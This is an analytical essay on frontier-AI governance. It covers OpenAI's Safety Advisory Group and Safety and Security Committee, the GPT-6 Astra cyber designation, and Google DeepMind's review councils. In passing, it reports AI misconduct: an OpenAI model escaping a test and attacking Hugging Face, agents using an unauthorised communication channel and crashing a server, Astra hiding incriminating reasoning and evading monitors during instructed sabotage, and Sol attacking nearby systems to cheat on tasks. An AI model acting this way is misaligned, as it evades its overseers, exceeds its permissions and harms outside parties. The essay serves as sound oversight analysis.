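Before a launch, OpenAI's staff run automated tests in each dangerous area and put the results in a Capabilities Report. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The SAG reads the report and weighs the scores against other evidence, such as doubts about the quality of a test. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", a slower study that may involve outside experts or laboratory experiments.

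A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The SAG can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release.

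| Question | The SAG | OpenAI's leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover a borderline model? | Makes the "final determination" | Has no stated role |
| Are the accounts of how a model could cause severe harm sound? | Reviews and approves them | Has no stated role |
| Has a model crossed a capability threshold? | Determines this | Has no stated role, but makes "all final decisions" |
| Do the safeguards reduce the risk enough? | Assesses this and makes a recommendation | Decides, and may accept the remaining risk |
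| Should OpenAI release the model? | Makes a recommendation | Decides |
| Should the framework change? | Makes a recommendation | Decides |

The SAG's role in deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is the hardest to classify. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold, so if the SAG has the final say on whether a model has reached it, its decision can delay a launch. But the framework also says that leadership can make decisions without the SAG's participation, because the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning to block a decision by delaying it. On a plain reading, a chief executive who disliked the SAG's finding, or didn't want to wait for it, could decide for himself whether the model had reached the threshold.

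This clause sets no deadline for the SAG and lets leadership go ahead before the SAG has read anything. The worry behind it is reasonable, because a committee that can always ask for one more study can block a launch indefinitely without saying no. But OpenAI could have addressed that worry by giving the SAG a deadline, after which leadership could go ahead.

### More duties than in 2023, but fewer witnesses

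OpenAI set up the SAG in December 2023 in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. That version already gave leadership the final decision and included the sentence about filibusters, but much else changed in April 2025.

The SAG gained authority over technical questions, including the power to approve the accounts of possible harm and the final say on borderline models. OpenAI also made the group explicitly responsible for overseeing whether the company follows the framework. The two reports were new as well, and OpenAI acknowledged that they parallel Anthropic's.

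It lost several things that connected it to people outside management:

- Leadership was to consult the board of directors before appointing members.
- A monthly report on risks went to the SAG, leadership and the board at the same time.
- When the SAG's chair sent a case to leadership, with a draft of the next steps, the board received it as well. The board was to get documents "without needing to proactively ask".
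- Independent auditors were to check the evaluations, as often as the SAG specified.
- The SAG was to call a safety drill at least once a year, to practise for a fast-moving emergency.

The 2025 version contains none of these commitments. A committee of the board can still demand reports and review decisions, but it may have to know what to ask for. Outside evaluators can still test a model if OpenAI considers this warranted and feasible. Under the 2023 version, employees were to see the reports and decisions, redacted where necessary, but now they may only request a summary.

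The standard the SAG applies also became looser. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below when staff repeated the dangerous-capability tests with the safeguards switched on. OpenAI later called this method flawed, and now asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The new standard may well be better, but it leaves more to the SAG's judgement and gives a chief executive more room to disagree with the group.

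The SAG probably knows more than it did in 2023 and decides slightly more on its own, but fewer people outside management would notice if leadership ignored it. That looks like a net loss for the group, because it can only advise on releases and much of its influence depends on who else hears the advice.

A third version is on the way. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. The items on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November don't include a new Preparedness Framework, so the 2025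 rules were apparently still in force then.

### August and September 2026: Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds in each dangerous area, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many important, well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. The first model OpenAI placed at this level was Astra, which it released as GPT-6 Astra.

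The designation took less than a month:

- **7 August.** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company disclosed that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements.
- **18 August.** OpenAI reported a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. This followed an incident in which a different OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.
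- **28 August.** OpenAI restarted that run under the new requirements.
- **1 September.** In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release.
- **3 September.** OpenAI released the model, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

The evidence on Astra's abilities was strong. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While taking that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In another exercise, it took over a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

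It was harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, and reasonable experts could have disagreed about whether to release the model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking nearby systems, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes get past the company's monitors.

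Under the framework, the SAG should have determined that Astra had crossed the threshold, assessed the safeguards and made a recommendation, and it probably did. But OpenAI doesn't mention the group in its four posts of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September, and attributes every judgement in them to "we". Readers can't tell from them whether the SAG recommended the release, wanted tighter limits or was divided, or whether leadership took its advice. Leaving this out didn't breach the framework, which commits OpenAI to publish its reasons for releasing a model but not the SAG's recommendation.

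The August pause also shows little about the SAG's influence, because chief executive Sam Altman supported the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "always said we would take action" if a model's abilities advanced faster than its work on safety. If the group and Altman disagreed at all, it was more likely over the September release.

In August, OpenAI gave its safety, security and research teams some power to pause training and testing, but the SAG has no comparable power over launches. When OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, they page these teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

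### Safeguards written after the fact

One criticism of the Astra designation is that OpenAI worked out the safeguards for Critical models only once it had one. The framework largely supports this criticism. It gives pages of example safeguards for the High level, but for Critical cyber abilities its only instruction is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when Astra arrived sixteen months later.

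On 18 August, some Astra training was running under requirements OpenAI had drawn up over the previous few weeks, while much other work remained paused.

In OpenAI's defence, it is hard to design protections against abilities that nobody has seen yet. The framework requires the company to specify the Critical standard before continuing, but not to publish it. OpenAI also stopped work that fell short, which was a considerable sacrifice, and resumed it as it put the controls in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several of these controls, including encryption of the saved model and alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it more widely. Arguably, the halt rule worked roughly as intended.

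The timing still made the SAG's job harder. A member who thought the safeguards were too weak had no published Critical standard to cite, because OpenAI was writing its requirements while preparing to release a nearly finished model. Anthropic was in a similar position in May 2025, when it relaxed a security standard eight days before it had to certify compliance.

In 2023, OpenAI planned for a slower version of these events in a worked example. In the example, staff forecast that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The SAG and the chief executive agree, training stops until safeguards are ready, and outside auditors confirm that the safeguards work. With Astra, OpenAI announced its conclusion after a few days of results.

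### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The SAG relies on others for its evidence, and in August 2026 a dispute broke out over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team that used to supply it. In 2023 OpenAI assigned the Preparedness team to test models, forecast risks and write the monthly report. The *Financial Times* reported in mid-August 2026 that the company had shut the team down at the end of July. According to a summary of the story, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over, with separate people responsible for biology and for cybersecurity, and OpenAI called the change streamlining ahead of its stock market flotation.

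An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated the article on 18 August.

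Both accounts describe specialists running separate areas, and they differ mostly on whether those specialists still amount to a team. Whether anyone combines the specialists' findings matters more for the SAG, because some of the worst risks cut across areas. According to the framework, a model with strong cyber skills that can also act alone for long periods might get round OpenAI's monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to track. Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. Jain may well have it, if she has the time and staff to assemble it.

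Either way, OpenAI was free to reorganise, because the 2025 framework doesn't assign any duties to the Preparedness team by name. The company can therefore change who gathers the SAG's evidence without amending its rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written mainly for regulators, still lists a "Head of Preparedness" among those who may propose changes to that document.

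Astra is mildly reassuring here. About a week after the reported change, OpenAI's staff recognised what the model might be able to do, and the company acted the next day. But a model that breaks into browsers through unknown flaws is hard to overlook. The Hugging Face incident is less reassuring, although it happened before the reported change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The SAG is vulnerable to the same kind of mistake because, although it has the final say on whether the framework covers a borderline model, somebody must first notice that the model is borderline.

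### The test case at OpenAI

On Tuesday, the evaluators send the SAG a Capabilities Report saying that the model has probably crossed a threshold. OpenAI can ask the group to handle it urgently. The uncertainty needn't cause much delay, since OpenAI has treated earlier models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Suppose the SAG finds by Wednesday that the model has reached the High threshold and its safeguards are inadequate. It recommends delaying the release or, because the framework asks it to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", releasing the model only to a few trusted customers.

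The chief executive can still launch on Thursday. The framework forbids the release of a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but he decides whether they do, and he may accept the remaining risk. If the SAG asks for another week of tests, he can launch without them. The launch also goes ahead if the SAG does nothing. After that, only the board or its Safety and Security Committee could stop him.

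He might also argue that a competitor has already released something just as dangerous. OpenAI may relax its safeguards for this reason only if it rigorously confirms the competitor's release, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, publicly acknowledges the change and keeps its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. These are good conditions, and meeting them by Thursday would be difficult. But OpenAI's leadership would decide whether the company had met them. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, requires its directors and trustees to approve a risk report that relies heavily on this argument.

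Appendix B makes clear that the SAG loses a dispute with OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer might win one, because Anthropic leaves open what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree.

### Is advice without a veto worth much?

The chief executive or someone he designates picks the members of the Safety Advisory Group, decides each year whether to keep them, and can act without them. People in that position tend to choose which disagreements to pursue, so the advice that reaches the chief executive may already be a compromise.

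The argument that the SAG can still restrain leadership rests on its written records. OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the SAG and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive, and can report a suspected breach of the framework. A chief executive who overrules the SAG therefore leaves a written record of its warning. If the launch goes badly, directors, journalists and lawyers will want to see that record, and most executives would think hard before taking that risk.

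The fear of a later inquiry best deters recklessness that is likely to come to light. Suppose that releasing a model with weak safeguards raises the chance of a catastrophe from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. That is a terrible gamble, but 99 times out of 100 no catastrophe follows, and nobody has reason to look up what the SAG recommended. The framework exists largely for risks of this kind, so the deterrent is weaker than it first appears.

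A veto might not help much by itself. The more power the SAG had, the more reason a chief executive would have to fill it with people who agree with him, and advisers may also speak more frankly when their word isn't final. Making the advice harder to ignore quietly would probably do more good. OpenAI could send every rejected recommendation straight to the board, much as the 2023 rules called for the SAG's chair to share every case with it. The company could also disclose, with each major release, whether the SAG had recommended it, which would have taken one sentence in Astra's case.

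## A board committee that can stop a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can overrule OpenAI's chief executive, who can overrule the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SSC is a small committee of directors on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. It can stop releases, and releases may also require its consent. OpenAI has promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee will keep these powers, so the company can't simply rewrite them as it can its Preparedness Framework. The committee's main weakness is that it relies on the company for information.

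### From advising the board to overseeing management

The committee could only advise when OpenAI's board formed it on 28 May 2024. Its job was to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions, starting with a 90-day review of the company's processes (OpenAI, 2024). Four of its members were directors: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, who was also chief executive. The other five were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Six of the nine members, including Altman, were therefore part of the management they were advising the board about.

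The committee's review led to a much more independent arrangement, which OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described on 16 September. Altman and the employees left the committee. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June.

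The new committee also had more power. Management would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed the committee's concerns. However, it would exercise this oversight "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether it could delay a release that most other directors wanted.

The third version came with OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when the company turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The SSC stayed with the nonprofit and kept its authority over the whole enterprise. OpenAI's first proposal, from December 2024, would have moved the nonprofit to charitable work in areas such as health and education, with no special say over model safety. Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers, campaigners and a former OpenAI employee, opposed the restructuring, but its *Statement on OpenAI's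 Restructuring* (2025) calls the final outcome a substantial improvement on that proposal.

### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

The two attorneys general had a say in the restructuring because they supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Both agreed not to object to it in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the full text of California's agreement, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises very similar terms.

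| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The SSC oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, at the nonprofit and the companies it controls | How far this reaches into everyday training and testing |
| Approval | A contract gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security | Which actions need approval, and what happens if the SSC does nothing |
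| Safeguards | The SSC can require safeguards, up to and including a halt to a release | Whether it can have a model withdrawn after launch |
| The chair | The chair has no seat on the PBC's board but may attend all its meetings, and receives the information that its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get on safety and security | Whether anyone must tell the chair what the PBC's directors haven't heard |
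| Resources | The PBC provides staff and other support that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge | How much of this the SSC has asked for |
| Changes | The nonprofit warns California's attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority | How much it could change without breaking the agreement |

The SSC's most valuable power is to halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. A chief executive who can decide that a model falls just short of a threshold can avoid many safety rules, but that decision wouldn't stop the SSC from halting the release. The committee doesn't have to show that anyone broke the Preparedness Framework, or even that the framework covers the danger it is worried about.

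On safety and security issues, the agreements also require members of the SSC and the PBC's board to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests, so a director who approved a risky launch couldn't defend the decision by citing a duty to investors, as a director of an ordinary company might.

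It is harder to say whether the SSC has a true consent right. "Approval right" suggests that a launch can't go ahead until the committee says yes. But the agreement describes the right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI had publicly described that practice as briefings plus the authority to delay. Kolter also said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). So the approval right might require OpenAI to wait for the committee's answer, or it might be the old power to object, described in stronger terms. The contract between the nonprofit and the PBC presumably settles this, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

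The SSC's powers, whatever their exact extent, are fairly secure. The California agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, by comparison, has approval rights under a policy that Anthropic's directors can amend after consulting it. Not For Private Gain quotes Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". She and her Californian counterpart can also act if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duties, for instance by allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Such neglect would be hard to prove, especially without records of how the SSC reached its decision, and Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to insist on such records.

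Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. That seems a fair reading of the text, but the directors may be less active in practice.

### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered a similar question in court in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins.

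He testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed a model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript in a second report on the restructuring, and Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, also reported the two formal requests.

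This is the best public evidence that the SSC does more than listen to briefings. The two delays also partly address a criticism from Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Weissman could fairly reply that a request nobody resisted is weak evidence of the nonprofit imposing its values.

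The informal delays may be more revealing than the formal ones. Kolter's account suggests that OpenAI doesn't normally release a major model until the SSC has finished its review, because questions can delay a launch only if OpenAI waits for the answers. That would amount to a consent right in practice. But management might be waiting only out of courtesy, and could stop doing so when a launch mattered enough to it.

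His testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge how strong the committee is:

- **The models.** Holding back a flagship for three months and a minor update for three days would each count as one delay.
- **The reasons.** The SSC may have found a danger that everyone else had missed, or asked for a delay that the safety teams already wanted.
- **The dates.** Either request could have come before the restructuring, when the committee worked under different arrangements.
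- **The total.** Two requests out of five reviews would suggest a demanding committee, and two out of fifty a relaxed one.
- **What "requested" means.** It could be a polite word for an order. It could also mean that management was free to refuse.

The lack of pushback is also ambiguous. Management may fully accept the committee's authority, or the committee may never have asked it to give up much.

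OpenAI has since publicly delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company held it back on 28 September 2026 after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The report doesn't mention the SSC, so it doesn't show whether the committee asked for the delay, endorsed it, or heard about it after management had decided. If OpenAI routinely disclosed the SSC's part in such decisions, the public would soon have a much better record than two undated requests.

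### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 is a harder test of the SSC than any planned release. Nobody had proposed to launch the models involved, so the committee had no release to halt. The test was whether anyone with authority heard the early warnings and acted on them.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain, whose account draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. As early as May, staff noticed that AI agents were communicating through a channel they weren't supposed to have, but didn't grasp what it meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to one of the company's evaluations, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". In early July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The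 attack followed, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

No public evidence shows whether the SSC knew about any of this before the attack. If nobody told the committee, OpenAI needs better rules on what its staff must report. If the committee did know and was willing to let the tests continue, the problem was its judgement, and the remedy might be different members or expert staff. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing a list of what it told the SSC and when.

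The first possibility seems quite likely, because OpenAI could have kept every published commitment to the SSC without telling it about the warnings. Management promised in 2024 to brief the committee on major releases and to give it regular reports on technical assessments and on models already released. These briefings and reports needn't mention a strange pattern in an internal test. Kolter also receives what the PBC's directors receive, but that wouldn't have helped if the staff who saw the warnings never took them to the directors. The SSC oversees "processes and practices", so it could have demanded prompt reports of this kind of incident, but whether it had done so isn't public.

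The committee's role after the attack is clearer. OpenAI said in July that the SSC would oversee its investigation. This is sensible, since the committee's members can question executives and then require changes. It is also slightly awkward, because a thorough investigation would examine whether the SSC itself should have known more, and someone other than the SSC would be better placed to judge that.

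In August, OpenAI announced new controls on training and testing, including more use of AI models to monitor other models. The controls would add about 20% to the computing cost of some parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the controls were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said the incident had underscored the urgency.

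The SSC has the authority to require controls like these. It may have done so, or management may have acted first and told the committee later. In early September, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to explain how it had kept the committee informed of incidents and what the committee had done about them.

### Part-time members, overlapping boards and a private contract

The SSC's members are part-time directors with other jobs. They oversee a company where about 200 people work on safety alone, according to Kolter's testimony as Lopatto and Field reported it. When OpenAI restructured, Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode, a co-author of Not For Private Gain, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the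 PBC. The nonprofit had hired people to run its grant programmes but still had no chief executive.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards and also testified in the Musk case, came closest to answering for OpenAI. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it didn't. He said the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

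Taylor has a point about research, because a second laboratory inside the nonprofit would be expensive and probably worse than the first. But the SSC does need perhaps five or ten people who can read evaluation reports closely, talk to the staff who wrote them and notice what is missing. Without them, it has to take the company's summary on trust.

The nonprofit could get this help quickly, because the PBC must provide reasonable support for free, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. So if the SSC lacks staff, the most likely reason is that that board hasn't insisted on them. Staff on loan from the PBC would know the systems well, but they might hesitate to embarrass colleagues they would soon work with again. A few permanent staff who answered only to the committee would be better.

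In early September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the board of the PBC that the nonprofit supervised. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors means almost nothing.

On safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission, whichever board they are sitting on, so legally their two roles shouldn't conflict. Directors on both boards must also have annual training on their duties, although outside lawyers and the PBC's own chief compliance officer provide it. But a legal duty doesn't stop directors from caring about a launch they have discussed for months in other meetings. OpenAI also hasn't said publicly what counts as a safety or security issue, so directors may not always agree on when the mission-only duty applies.

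Some directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo's company runs Poe, a service that Not For Private Gain describes as a major OpenAI customer. There is no evidence that this has influenced him. But an SSC member whose business buys OpenAI's models could have a reason to want new ones released on time, and a stricter rule would keep such people off the committee.

Shareholders can also pressure the committee. With a two-thirds vote they can remove directors of the PBC, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. An SSC member who sits on both boards and keeps blocking profitable launches could lose their PBC seat, though this doesn't apply to Kolter, who isn't on the PBC board.

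Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the nonprofit's financial stake in the PBC might tempt the SSC to favour speed. The nonprofit owned about 26% of the PBC after the restructuring, and it will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This incentive seems a smaller problem than the commercial ties, since the extra shares would go to a charity and not to the directors.

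The secrecy of the documents that define the SSC's powers may be the easiest problem to fix. These are a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 and the later contract with the PBC. OpenAI had published neither by early September 2026, but it must give the contract to California's attorney general, so at least one outsider can check it. There may be good reasons to keep the SSC's discussions of particular models confidential, but they don't apply to a description of its powers. Publication will matter more as OpenAI prepares to sell shares to the public, because Not For Private Gain calls for confirmation that the committee's contractual rights will survive.

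### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The Foundation said that in that role he would recuse himself from model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI.

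In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 4% chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and a 15% chance within three years, though he stresses that these figures are rough and subjective. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he believes developers should slow down where necessary. He was encouraged that the SSC's other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership take these issues seriously.

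Christiano's appointment adds expertise, since Kolter is no longer the committee's only AI researcher and Christiano knows from experience how OpenAI trains its models. It helps less with the committee's limited time, because he is also a director with another job. Christiano thinks the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and the SSC has so far offered very little of either.

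The committee now probably has five members: Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Kolter and Christiano sit only on the nonprofit's board, and the other three were still on both boards in early September. If the committee decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano, its two most independent members, need one more vote to halt a release.

Christiano's arrival also appears to meet a deadline. OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026, within a year of the restructuring, a second director would join the SSC's chair in serving only on the nonprofit's board. In early September it hadn't named one, and the two directors it had added in July joined both boards. Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, so he clearly satisfies the Delaware Department of Justice's published terms, which call for at least two directors, including the chair, who don't serve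 on that board.

The California Attorney General's agreement is worded a little differently and refers to a "current" nonprofit director. This more naturally means anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives, so Christiano would count in California too. It could also mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025, in which case an existing director would have to give up a PBC seat. The Foundation linked Christiano's appointment to the agreements in general terms but didn't say that it was meant to meet this requirement.

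OpenAI also promised that the PBC would publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. None had appeared by early September 2026, but the first wasn't due until about the end of October. The agreement doesn't require the report to mention the SSC. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include when and how the committee used its powers, and exactly how much money and how many staff it receives. Without these details, the report would add little to what Kolter said in court.

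### The test case before the committee

In the test case, the evaluators' report on Tuesday goes first to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would normally learn of the problem when management briefs it before Thursday's launch. The committee would therefore depend on management for its information, even though management wants to go ahead with the launch.

If the briefing takes place on Wednesday and is honest, the committee is in a very strong position. Five people can meet by video that evening and halt the release without settling whether the model has "probably" or definitely crossed the threshold. It wouldn't help the chief executive to say that a competitor already sells something just as dangerous, unless he could explain why that made the launch good for humanity. The SSC can also require safeguards, so it could insist that only a few trusted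 customers get the model until those are ready. Or it could ask for more data, which Kolter says has often been enough to cause a delay.

If the SSC can't agree by Thursday, the launch goes ahead unless the unpublished contract gives the committee a true consent right.

Altman would find it hard to defy a refusal from the committee. He can't replace Kolter, who answers to the nonprofit's board, and Altman is only one of its roughly eleven directors. Anthropic's chief executive, by contrast, might be able to replace a Responsible Scaling Officer who refused a release. If Altman launched anyway, the nonprofit's board could remove the PBC's directors and appoint others willing to dismiss him, and the attorneys general could go to court. Neither would happen within days, but Altman would know that both were possible.

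He would have a better chance if the committee never got to refuse. He could class the model as a minor update that doesn't need a briefing, or brief the SSC an hour before the launch. The committee might also have finished its review the week before, when the results still looked fine, and nobody might think to reopen it. Kolter could still hear of the warning if it reached the PBC's board or if a worried employee called him. OpenAI could make this depend much less on luck by requiring evaluators to report any finding of a probable threshold crossing to the SSC the same day, and by barring the launch until the committee replies.

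## Review councils inside a large corporation: Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, promises not to release a dangerous model until an internal body has found the remaining risk acceptable. On paper, this gives the body the power to block a release, but DeepMind no longer identifies the body in its safety framework. An earlier version listed three councils, and Google has since described two more bodies elsewhere. DeepMind belongs to Google, which belongs to Alphabet, so its reviewers work for a parent company that controls the products and has its own reasons to launch them quickly.

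### Three councils, named once

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the framework's first version on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. DeepMind has revised the framework three times since, and each substantial rewrite has changed which governance bodies it mentions.

| Version | Bodies named | What the text has governance bodies do |
|---|---|---|
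| 1.0, May 2024 | None | DeepMind is "exploring" whether to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model reaches a test threshold |
| 2.0, February 2025 | AGI Safety Council, Responsibility and Safety Council, Google Trust & Compliance Council | Review and approve response plans; judge safety cases before general release; the AGI Safety Council also reviews how DeepMind carries out the framework |
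| 3.0, September 2025 | None | Judge safety cases before any external release; review updates to the framework |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None | Judge the remaining risk before any external release; review updates to the framework |

DeepMind draws up a response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold", an early warning that the model may soon reach a critical capability level (DeepMind's name for its main capability thresholds). A safety case is a written argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

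Under the February 2025 version (Google DeepMind, 2025), response plans were to be "reviewed and approved by appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the three councils. The power to approve plans is stronger than the power to make recommendations, which is what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. But the list of councils was joined by "and/or", so DeepMind could choose which to ask, and "such as" allowed it to use a different body instead.

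Seven months later, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped the names of these bodies and gave the decision on a safety case to "the appropriate governance function", which could be a committee, a department or one manager. The timing was odd, because Google DeepMind (2025) explained in its announcement of that version that it had sharpened its thresholds to identify the threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance".

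The reason may simply be that large companies often rename and merge committees and don't want to reissue a safety framework each time. DeepMind could still keep the list of committees on a web page.

### A later check that covers more releases

A change in timing matters more than the loss of the names. Under version 2.0, a council had to approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, which could be months before launch, and the plan could put further development on hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 keep response plans but don't require anyone in particular to approve them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also allows a plan to include moving the alert threshold if DeepMind judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That may be sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but a second body ought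 to see the decision.

The commitment to pause has also weakened. In the first version, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that if a model reached a test threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add other protocols to keep the model within safe limits. Version 2.0 said that a plan "may involve" a pause. The two versions after that don't mention one, though both still aim to prevent the deployment of models that pose unacceptable risks.

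But the check before release now covers much more. Version 2.0 required it only for "general availability", wording that did not cover preview or trial releases. Since version 3.0 it has applied to every external deployment of a model that has reached a critical level. Version 3.1 extends it to a lower set of thresholds, for significant but not severe harm. The check also covers high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research, if the model has reached a threshold for AI research or for undermining human control. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon needs no such approval for internal use, because DeepMind considers background checks and access limits enough to manage the risk from its own staff.

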